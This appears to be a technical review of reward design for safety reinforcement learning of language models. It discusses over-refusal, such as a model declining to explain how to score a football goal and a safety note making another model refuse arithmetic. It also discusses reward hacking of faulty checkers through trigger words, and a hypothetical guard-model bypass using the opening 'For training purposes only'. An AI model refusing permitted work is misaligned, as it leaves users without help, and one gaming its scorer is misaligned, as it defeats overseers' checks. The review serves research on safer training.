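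On a harmless prompt, nearly every response is safe, so the scores tie and GRPO does not update the policy. If the policy learns to refuse adversarial prompts, it can also start refusing harmless ones without lowering its reward.

A reward that scores only safety also gives full marks to useless answers that aren't refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) points out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could reply that cocktails are sweet.

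### Training the same model with and without a helpfulness term

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a direct test of this. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either answer directly or reason first, on plainly worded and adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The training algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Before training, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team removed prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe because they would give no training signal. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode, with no benign prompts in either set.

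The first reward used only Qwen3Guard's labels. With $t$ for the reasoning trace and $y$ for the final answer, it was

$$r_{\text{guard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ and } y \text{ are both safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label "controversial" counted as not safe. The second reward, called hybrid, added a helpfulness score $W$ from a reward model named WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

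$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ W) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ W) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, with invented helpfulness scores, a complete phone script with a $W$ of 4 would get a reward of −10, a refusal with a $W$ of 1 would get −5, and safe partial help with a $W$ of 2 would get 2. An unsafe response's reward can't exceed −10, however helpful the response is. The reward function always penalizes a refusal, even when the prompt is harmful, but normally less than it penalizes an unsafe answer.

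The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. It used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, to judge safety instead of Qwen3Guard, because the policy might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. Arena-Hard-v2 tests general helpfulness, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge. All figures below are percentages.

| Mode | Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 | GPQA |
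|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

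The guard-only reward produced a model that was almost perfectly safe but refused almost everything. The refusal rate isn't broken down into harmful and benign prompts. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the non-thinking model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones. Scores on the ability tests barely changed, so a developer who watched only those and the safety score would have thought the training had worked.

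With the hybrid reward, the model refused less often than before training and was much safer according to both judges. Because every training prompt was harmful, the change must have come from the reward rather than from practice on benign requests. However, the model's GPQA score in thinking mode fell by 4.7 points.

The two judges give different estimates of how safe the hybrid model is. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard labeled 1.9% of its responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B labeled 13.5%, about seven times as many. This is partly because Qwen3-235B is stricter, as it also labeled more responses unsafe before training (52.5%, compared with WildGuard's 35.3%). But the estimated benefit of training also depends on the judge, with unsafe responses falling by about 95% under WildGuard's labels and about 74% under Qwen3-235B's.

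One likely reason is that the hybrid reward discourages refusals even on harmful prompts. The model therefore has to look for partial answers, and judges disagree more about those than about flat refusals. The formula may also have let borderline content through, because it penalizes "unsafe" responses and the Qwen Team doesn't specify whether that includes "controversial" ones. Another possibility is that the policy learned to write harmful answers that guard models tend to miss. To find out, someone would have to read the answers on which the judges disagree.

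Qwen3-235B isn't a fully independent judge, because a closely related model helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3Guard may therefore miss some of the same unsafe answers, and the real unsafe rate could be higher than 13.5%. A developer deciding whether to release such a model should plan around the 86.5% safety rate rather than the 98.1%.

### Sums, products and gates

The hybrid reward counts helpfulness in full only if a response passes the safety check. Adding or multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can reward a harmful answer for being useful.

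Suppose a man who says he repairs phones asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing. The next table gives invented scores for four responses, with the reward and, in brackets, the GRPO advantage under each method. In this example, the gate sets the reward to the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.8, and to the safety score minus 1 otherwise.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product | Gate |
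|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 (−0.63) | 0.10 (−0.64) | 0.10 (+0.73) |
| Explains the law and how to check one's own phone for spyware | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 (+0.63) | 0.30 (+0.50) | 0.30 (+1.12) |
| Names suitable spyware and where to hide it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 (+1.26) | 0.45 (+1.36) | −0.50 (−0.44) |
| Gives complete instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 (−1.26) | 0.00 (−1.22) | −1.00 (−1.42) |

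With the average, the response that names the spyware scores highest because its 0.6 gain in helpfulness over the legal explanation outweighs its 0.5 loss in safety. The product does not reward the complete instructions, but it still scores the partial leak highest. Only the gate makes both harmful responses less likely and both safe ones more likely. It also still ranks the harmful responses, so GRPO would get a useful signal even from a group in which every response failed.

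Changing the weights doesn't fully repair the sum. If the weights are $w_s$ for safety and $w_h$ for helpfulness, a gain of $\Delta h$ in helpfulness makes up for a loss of $\Delta s$ in safety whenever

$$w_h\,\Delta h > w_s\,\Delta s$$

In the example, raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.6 ranks the legal explanation first. But a large safety weight brings back over-refusal, because scorers often give an explanation a slightly lower safety score than a refusal. If the legal explanation scored 0.95 for safety instead of 1, then with weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, its total would be 0.885, below the refusal's 0.91. The right weight depends on the scores, which vary from prompt to prompt.

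Adding rewards together can also make it unclear which part of a response went wrong. *RAPO* (2026) gives the model's reasoning about risk a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and its final response a reward of −1 or 1, then adds the two. Sound reasoning followed by a bad response gets a total of 0, and so does poor reasoning followed by a good response.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, as OpenAI does in safe-completion training, works better when the safety score drops steeply at the first usable detail. With a safety score of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the response that names the spyware would get a reward of 0.18, less than the legal explanation gets.

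A gate needs separate scores for safety and helpfulness, because with a single blended score the code can't distinguish a useful but harmful answer from a harmless but mediocre one. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open chat models, explains that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to score both well. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each, though about a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness examples.

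A gate also shifts GRPO's updates from avoiding harm toward improving helpfulness as training goes on. Suppose four responses get hybrid rewards of −10, 1, 2 and 3. The unsafe response gets an advantage of −1.72, and the three safe ones get +0.38, +0.57 and +0.76, so most of the update teaches the model to avoid harm. If a safe response with a reward of 0 replaces the unsafe one, the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and the update depends only on differences in helpfulness.

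Gates also have weaknesses. The cutoff in the spyware example treats safety scores of 0.81 and 1 alike, so the policy gains no reward for removing small leaks that pass. The caps in the hybrid reward work only if ordinary helpfulness scores are well above −5. With a reward model whose scores are usually around −20, $\min(-10, W)$ would equal $W$, and the safety check would do nothing. A developer who changes the helpfulness model should reset the caps to suit its typical scores. A placeholder that returns 1 passes every response through the gate, so only the helpfulness scores distinguish one response from another, just as in a sum.

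Another method is to use the lowest score as the reward instead of the average. Chen and colleagues do this for benign prompts, so that a response can't earn a high reward by being safe but useless. Suppose a refusal of a benign request scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 1 for honesty, while a clumsy but usable answer scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The refusal has the higher average, at 0.70 against 0.67, but the usable answer has the higher minimum, at 0.6 against 0.1.

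None of these projects compared a sum, a product and a gate in otherwise identical training runs. The support for a gate comes from the arithmetic and from the Qwen Team's experiment, which compared a gate only with a reward that had no helpfulness term. A gate is still the best default, because a developer can see from the formula that a response labelled unsafe will never outscore an ordinary safe one.

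### A separate reward for each kind of prompt

Instead of combining the scores for every response, a developer can score harmful prompts for safety and harmless ones for helpfulness, as Latif and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues also do this in TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which uses GRPO to train small models that reason before they answer. On a harmful prompt, a moderation API scores the answer in each category of harm. If $m$ is the highest of these scores, the reward is

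$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff at 0.1 gives the policy some freedom to explore, since small differences between safe answers don't affect the reward. On a harmless prompt, a general reward model called GRM scores how well the answer does the task, and a sigmoid converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A response in the wrong format gets 0 on either kind of prompt.

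To test whether the split was worthwhile, Kim and colleagues also used GRM as the reward on harmful prompts. Both approaches, and a combination of them, gave similar trade-offs between safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The split reward offered a wider range of trade-offs, so the developer could reach a higher level of safety by accepting more refusals. The split therefore makes the balance easier to adjust, but this comparison doesn't show that it produces a better model at any given setting.

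A split reward also depends on correct prompt labels. If a harmful prompt is labeled harmless, the policy is rewarded only for helpfulness, which has the same effect as a constant safety score. Even with correct labels, refusing is the surest way to score well on a harmful prompt. TARS, like Latif and colleagues' reward, has no separate safety score for answers to harmless prompts.

It also matters how the reward for harmless prompts defines a good answer. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, start with $1 - p_{\text{ref}}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a judge's probability that the response is a refusal. With this reward, a vague answer scores as well as an excellent one, provided that neither is a refusal. Their alternative adds the judge's expected helpfulness score $\mathbb{E}[h]$, on a scale from 0 to 4:

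$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{ref}}$$

On harmless prompts, the reward depends on both helpfulness and the probability that the response is a refusal. If two answers each have a refusal probability of 0.05, an excellent one with a helpfulness of 3 gets a reward of 0.70, and a vague one with a helpfulness of 1 gets 0.20. On harmful prompts, the reward is the judge's probability that the response is not harmful. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this combination reduced the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a public test set, from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, so rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts did not stop the model from becoming much safer on harmful ones.

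*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores safety on every prompt but gives it less weight on harmless ones. Its method, ASCL, gives a safe answer to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. A safe answer to a harmless prompt that sounds sensitive gets 0.5 points for safety, plus 1.0 if it complies with the request. The code subtracts 0.4 for each faulty use of a tool for looking up safety rules, then multiplies the total by pass-or-fail checks for correct format and for not inventing rules.

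The multiplied checks work as gates, but the safety score doesn't, so on a sensitive prompt an unsafe answer that complies gets 1.0 while a refusal gets 0.5. Unsafe answers should be rare here because the prompts in this group are supposed to be harmless. A developer who copies the formula can fix the scoring by awarding the compliance point only to safe answers.

### Which prompts to train on

A helpfulness reward for harmless prompts has no effect unless the training data includes such prompts. In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, and the responses became much shorter. When they asked one of these models "How do I shoot a goal in football?", it politely declined. Its reasoning mentioned the risk of injuring another player and concluded that it was "better to err on the side of caution".

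A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the same question at length. The mixed training had stopped the refusal, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with a general reward model, gave poor football advice. It recommended aiming for the top of the crossbar.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, found the same problem in a different kind of defender. They train a small model to write a short safety note, which is placed before the user's prompt and passed with it to a larger model. After training only on adversarial prompts, the small model was given a school arithmetic problem about children following an ice cream truck. It wrote a note warning that the problem was an attempt to get past safety filters and telling the larger model to refuse. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,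 had solved the problem correctly without the note, but with it replied, "I can't fulfill requests that might be used to create harm."

Their remedy was to add 1,000 arithmetic problems that the larger model had solved in all sixteen attempts, so that a wrong answer would probably be the note's fault. This created a new difficulty. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards tie, so Zhang and colleagues made part of the reward depend on length:

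$$r = 0.8 + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a correct answer and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed. A wrong answer gets 0. The length term breaks the ties, but when every answer in a group is correct, GRPO trains the model only to be brief.

After this training, the defender lowered the larger models' scores on two tests of arithmetic and general knowledge by only 0.29 points on average. This shows it had stopped treating ordinary questions as attacks. But arithmetic problems can't test whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

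Training data should include ambiguous prompts, which are harmless but look toxic. For TARS, Kim and colleagues take theirs from OR-Bench, a collection of such prompts. One asks for a tutorial on creating a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure. Half of the harmless prompts in TARS are ambiguous and half are ordinary instructions. Replacing the ambiguous ones with ordinary instructions led to more refusals without making the models safer.

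The ASCL results also show the effect of ambiguous prompts and its limits. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the 8-billion-parameter model refused. The sensitive prompts in its training data came from OR-Bench, so the table separates the OR-Bench test from the average of the other four tests.

| Stage of training | OR-Bench test | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.1 | 2.6 |
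| After imitating worked examples | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Reinforcement learning reversed most of the over-refusal that imitation had caused. The model ended up refusing less than it had at the start on OR-Bench, but somewhat more on the other four tests. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal on prompts from a source that the training data didn't use. The model's average safety score rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, but that final figure may be too high because Qwen3Guard supplied both the training reward and the final safety labels.

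Developers can adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness by changing the proportion of harmful prompts in training. Kim and colleagues trained TARS models on 2,000 prompts each, with the harmful share ranging from 10% to 90%. As the share increased, the models became safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and produced shorter reasoning. Lee and colleagues use 40% harmful prompts, 30% borderline ones and 30% general instructions. This mix is a sensible starting point, and the developer can lower the harmful share if the model begins refusing borderline requests.

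Some training runs may not need benign prompts. The Qwen Team used none, but its hybrid reward penalized refusals directly. *CHASE* reports that benign examples were unnecessary during GRPO but critical in the imitation stage that followed. This is probably because its model still refused erratically after GRPO, so the result is weak evidence for leaving benign prompts out of a run that works better.

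Even a good mix leaves some over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that TARS refused harmless requests more often than their own model, SEAR. They attribute much over-refusal to models committing to a refusal before reasoning about what an ambiguous request might mean. On harmful prompts, SEAR's training rewards the reasoning trace for exploring harmful interpretations, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safe.

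At first, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, eventually even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Training stabilized when they applied each reward only to the text it measured. They kept harmless prompts in the training data to prevent the model from refusing everything. SEAR's reasoning traces contain harmful material by design, so the method suits only products that hide the trace from users.

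## How scoring errors change what the model learns

Every safety scorer misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. If these errors are random, training usually still moves the policy in the right direction, but more slowly. A scorer with very few errors can still fail badly if the policy can learn to trigger them. Training can also be slow when a scorer ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly identical scores.

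### Youden's J

Two error rates describe a scorer that gives only 0 or 1. The missed-harm rate, $m$, is the share of unsafe responses that it scores 1. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of safe responses that it scores 0. Youden's J combines them:

$$J = 1 - m - f$$

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in the literature. In studies of programs that check mathematics or code, it means a wrong answer that passes, which corresponds to missed harm. In studies of guard models, it usually means a false alarm, where the model flags a safe response.

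Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict what GRPO will learn. Suppose the policy's response to a prompt is unsafe with probability $p$. A safe response gets a reward of 1 with probability $1-f$, so its average reward is $1-f$. An unsafe response gets an average reward of $m$. The difference between these averages is $1-f-m$, or J. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. This is the reward spread. The expected advantages of safe and unsafe responses therefore differ by

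$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{safe}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsafe}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q = (1-f)(1-p) + mp$ is the share of all responses that pass. The formula is exact only for large groups, because a small group gives rough estimates of the mean and the spread.

For example, a guard model might miss 20% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, which gives a J of 0.7. If 30% of the policy's responses are unsafe, 69% of all responses pass and the spread is 0.46. The expected advantage is +0.45 for a safe response and −1.06 for an unsafe one, a gap of 1.51. The next table compares this guard model with other scorers for the same policy.

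| Scorer | Missed-harm rate | False-alarm rate | J | Spread | Expected advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | +2.18 |
| Guard model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.46 | +1.51 |
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guard model with its labels swapped | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.46 | −1.51 |

A constant placeholder has a J of 0 whether it always returns 1, which flags no safe responses but misses all harm, or always returns 0, which catches all harm but flags every safe response. Its rewards also have zero spread, unlike a coin flip's, so it produces no update.

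Accuracy can hide this failure. If 95% of the responses in a test set are safe, a stub that always returns 1 is 95% accurate, even though it gives harmful responses the same score as safe ones.

The same reasoning applies to graded scores, with J replaced by the average score of safe responses minus the average score of unsafe ones. If a scorer averages 0.8 on safe responses and 0.6 on unsafe ones, the difference is 0.2, but a developer who looks only at the safe responses might still think the scores are good.

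### What J predicts

With only two kinds of response, safe and unsafe, Rad and colleagues derive how the probability of an unsafe response changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. As long as the policy produces both kinds of response, every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, unsafe responses become rarer. If it is zero, their frequency has no consistent trend, and if it is negative, they come to dominate. Rad and colleagues estimate that a scorer with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same point, and they conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome.

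Learning is fastest when about half the responses are unsafe. With a perfect scorer, $p$ falls about 19 times as fast on a prompt that elicits unsafe responses 30% of the time as on one that elicits them 3% of the time. This is one reason to train on adversarial prompts rather than plainly worded ones that the policy already refuses.

The theory also predicts that when several kinds of response are equally safe, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If the scorer gives a 1 to both refusals and safe partial help, a policy that already refuses more often should therefore drift towards refusing.

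A KL penalty changes the predicted final result. The policy then settles where any further gain in reward would be offset by the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a positive J, it ends up safer than it started but never perfectly safe, and a weaker scorer leaves it closer to the start. Random errors can therefore leave more harm in the finished model, however long training continues. With a negative J, the penalty limits the damage, but training still makes the model less safe.

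### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly changed some of the results to control the checker's error rates. They trained the model for 1,410 steps using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

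| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. A J of −0.1 almost completely destroyed the model's ability to program, which is a surprisingly severe effect for a slightly misleading checker. The training software may have contributed by giving a reward of 0 to responses over the length limit. If a failing model writes longer responses, the effective J falls further below zero.

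The claim that noise doesn't change the final result has weaker support. When training stopped, every run with a noisy checker was behind the run with a perfect checker. More training might have closed the gap, but the runs were too short to tell.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, passing wrong programs did more damage than failing correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are especially dangerous, but for random errors this depends on how good the policy already is. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the expected advantage gap in groups of eight is about a quarter larger for a checker whose only error is failing correct programs. When 90% of responses are safe, the gap is instead about a quarter larger for a scorer whose only error is missing harm, because false alarms would hit most of the group and the rare harmful response would no longer stand out. A safety developer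 whose policy is already mostly safe should therefore not assume that random false alarms do less damage than missed harm.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems. Each program's reward was the share of its unit tests it passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses at once. The table gives each run's best validation score, averaged over the four to six runs in each setting. The untrained model scored 0.487.

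| Groups reversed | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

The model tolerated a lot of noise, but with 90 validation problems and few runs, the results in the first rows could miss real losses of a few points.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The best score was 0.892 with both rates at 0.05 and 0.781 with both at 0.50. In the second case, J is 0 and the score still rose far above 0.487. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the reward also included a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a proper code block, and the noise never affected that penalty. Early responses often ran out of space before they finished, so a model could gain a lot by learning to finish its answer in the right format. Each cell of this grid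 also used a single random seed and reported the best checkpoint. The result is therefore not a clean test of a J of 0, but it suggests that a format reward can make a run with an uninformative scorer look successful.

The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when the errors reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed single responses and 0.854 when they reversed single tests. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average training signal still points in the correct direction, at 80% of its normal strength. Reversing single responses scrambles the ranking within a group. Guard models often misjudge one response and not its neighbours, so the results for whole-group errors may be too optimistic for them. However, most of these comparisons had only one or two runs.

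Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell for the rest of training while the judge's rewards rose. Both judges recognized over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one passed wrong programs more often. Because each judge scored programs from a different policy, the comparison can't isolate the cause.

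### Errors that repeat

Random noise in these experiments changes each time the policy receives a prompt. But a real scorer tends to make the same mistake on the same response every time, so its errors don't average out.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data existed. One group of runs used the original tests for 250 Python tasks, about three per task. These tests often pass wrong programs. The other group used about 105 extra tests per task. Everything else was identical, including the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and the 400 steps of GRPO.

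The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but had little effect on what the model learned. On new tasks, runs with stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. About 48% of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones were incorrect. The rest reflected faults in the stronger tests or other artifacts.

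The effect was probably small because the wrongly rewarded programs had no shared trick for the policy to learn. The untrained models already made the same errors, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. Zhang limits the conclusion to short runs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find something to exploit.

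### How much noise is too much?

Other studies have produced conflicting results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reference answers corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise in mathematics training, with measurable losses when 20 to 30% of the answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well with 40% of rewards reversed as with none, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. A reversal rate of 30% gives a J of 0.4, at which the theory predicts that Llama would learn more slowly but not collapse.

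This is partly because a single J averages over prompts. In the weak-supervision study, each corrupted answer was the model's most frequent wrong answer. On questions with corrupted answers, the checker rewarded that wrong answer and rejected the correct one, so J was negative for them even when it was positive overall.

A safety scorer can have the same problem. Suppose it has a J of 0.9 on nine tenths of the prompts. On the remaining tenth, which ask for scripts to deceive bank customers, it misses 90% of harmful responses and flags 30% of safe ones. J is −0.2 on those prompts and 0.79 overall. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it would directly reward the harmful scripts despite the high overall J. Learning from the other prompts might carry over and prevent this, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

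### Evidence from safety training

The experiments on J used code, where running a program is a fairly reliable way to check it. The algebra applies to any yes-or-no score, but the claim that safety training tolerates similar levels of scoring error is an inference. Safety labels are more subjective, and adversarial prompts are chosen to be hard to judge.

The closest direct test is *CleanRM* (2026), which trained reward models on noisy safety preferences and then used them in GRPO. It compared ordinary reward-model training with methods that correct for wrong labels. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the safety score on HarmBench was 0.665 after ordinary training and 0.705 or 0.727 with two existing correction methods. On another safety test, FFT, the two existing methods raised the score from 0.287 to 0.401 and 0.432, and *CleanRM*'s own method raised it by 79.5%, to about 0.52. Fewer errors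 in the reward model therefore produced a safer policy. But because the paper compared correction methods, its results don't show the level of error at which training stops working.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's internal activity to choose which safety preferences to alter. Changing a small amount of this data weakened or strengthened safety without affecting general chat performance. A few errors in the right preferences can therefore weaken safety, and a developer who checks only ordinary conversation would miss the damage.

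A negative J can easily arise by accident. Moderation APIs usually return a probability of harm, and if the code uses it as the reward without subtracting it from 1, the most harmful response gets the highest reward. Swapping the two label positions when reading a guard model's logits has the same effect.

In an early OpenAI project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a model to continue text in a positive tone (Ziegler et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write exactly that. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. A model can therefore produce fluent text and a smoothly rising reward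 even when the sign of the reward is reversed.

More recent work suggests that the damage can spread beyond the training task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on narrow sets of questions, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers. The models became misaligned more generally, and the effect was stronger in models without earlier safety training.

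### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The theory of J assumes that a scorer's error rate depends only on whether a response is safe, so the policy can't do anything to get more errors. Many real errors are systematic, meaning that they also depend on a feature such as a phrase, a format or a language. If the policy can produce that feature, it can raise the error rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the effect of scoring errors using arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B using an accurate checker to which they added one fault at a time. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly caused a delay, because the model soon stopped using that format.

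The effects were more serious when the checker accepted wrong answers. In one run, it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word while doing mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy stopped improving early. In another run, the trigger was "python". The model began to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and then made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

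These outcomes depended on how often the model already used the trigger, how much reward it gained by doing so, and whether the behaviour that came with the trigger interfered with the real task. The initial error rate did not predict them. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

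The same thing could happen to a safety scorer. Suppose a guard model is perfect except that it accepts any response beginning "For training purposes only". At first, the policy's responses to the phone-script prompt are 60% safe, 38% openly harmful and 2% harmful with this opening. The guard model misses 5% of the harmful responses, so J is 0.95. GRPO removes the openly harmful responses but rewards the disguised ones as if they were safe, whereas random misses would let it keep making all harmful responses less likely. If the safe and disguised responses stay in the same ratio, the policy ends up about 97% safe and 3% harmful. Every remaining harmful response has the special opening, so the guard model misses all of them and J falls to 0. All responses now get the same reward, so training stops.

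A helpfulness reward makes this worse. The disguised script passes the safety check and is more useful to the fraudster than a refusal, so GRPO reinforces it over the safe responses. Even a gate does not prevent this, because it relies on the same faulty safety score. Harmful responses that would otherwise have been rare can therefore become the policy's main behaviour.

LLM judges can fail in ways similar to keyword detectors. Gupta and Joshi describe one that tended to accept generic openings. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". They also cite a judge without reference answers whose ability to reject wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. J therefore depends on both the scorer and the policy, so a value measured before training can become outdated.

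Training an attacker against the policy, as Wen and colleagues do, may not uncover these errors. The attacker gets no reward for a prompt that draws out harm the scorer misses, so training doesn't reinforce prompts like it.

### When the policy and the reward model fail together

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to find the reward model's mistakes. A language model called the Safety Mentor builds each adversarial prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, a supposed forensics expert might ask for a realistic deepfake as a courtroom demonstration. The Safety Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A judge then grades the policy's own answer, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. The failures fall into three types.

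| Type | Policy | Reward model | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers safely | Gives the prepared harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| B | Answers harmfully | Gives harm a low score | Policy |
| C | Answers harmfully | Gives harm a high score | Both |

In a type B failure, ordinary reinforcement learning should help because the reward favors the safe answer. In type C, more training can reinforce the harmful behavior. Type A is easy to overlook because the policy currently behaves well, but the reward model would reward the harmful answer if the policy produced it.

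Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model using the type A and type C failures. They add general helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Then they train the policy on the type B and type C prompts, using the repaired model to compute the reward. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model has 4 billion parameters.

The next table compares the policy after helpfulness training with two versions that also had safety training, one on 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other on 4,000 examples from the Safety Mentor. The first four rows give the percentage of responses judged completely safe. The last row gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, so lower is better.

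| Test | Helpfulness training only | General safety data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28 | 67 | 96 |
| StrongReject | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| XSTest, wrongly refused | 7 | 9 | 10 |

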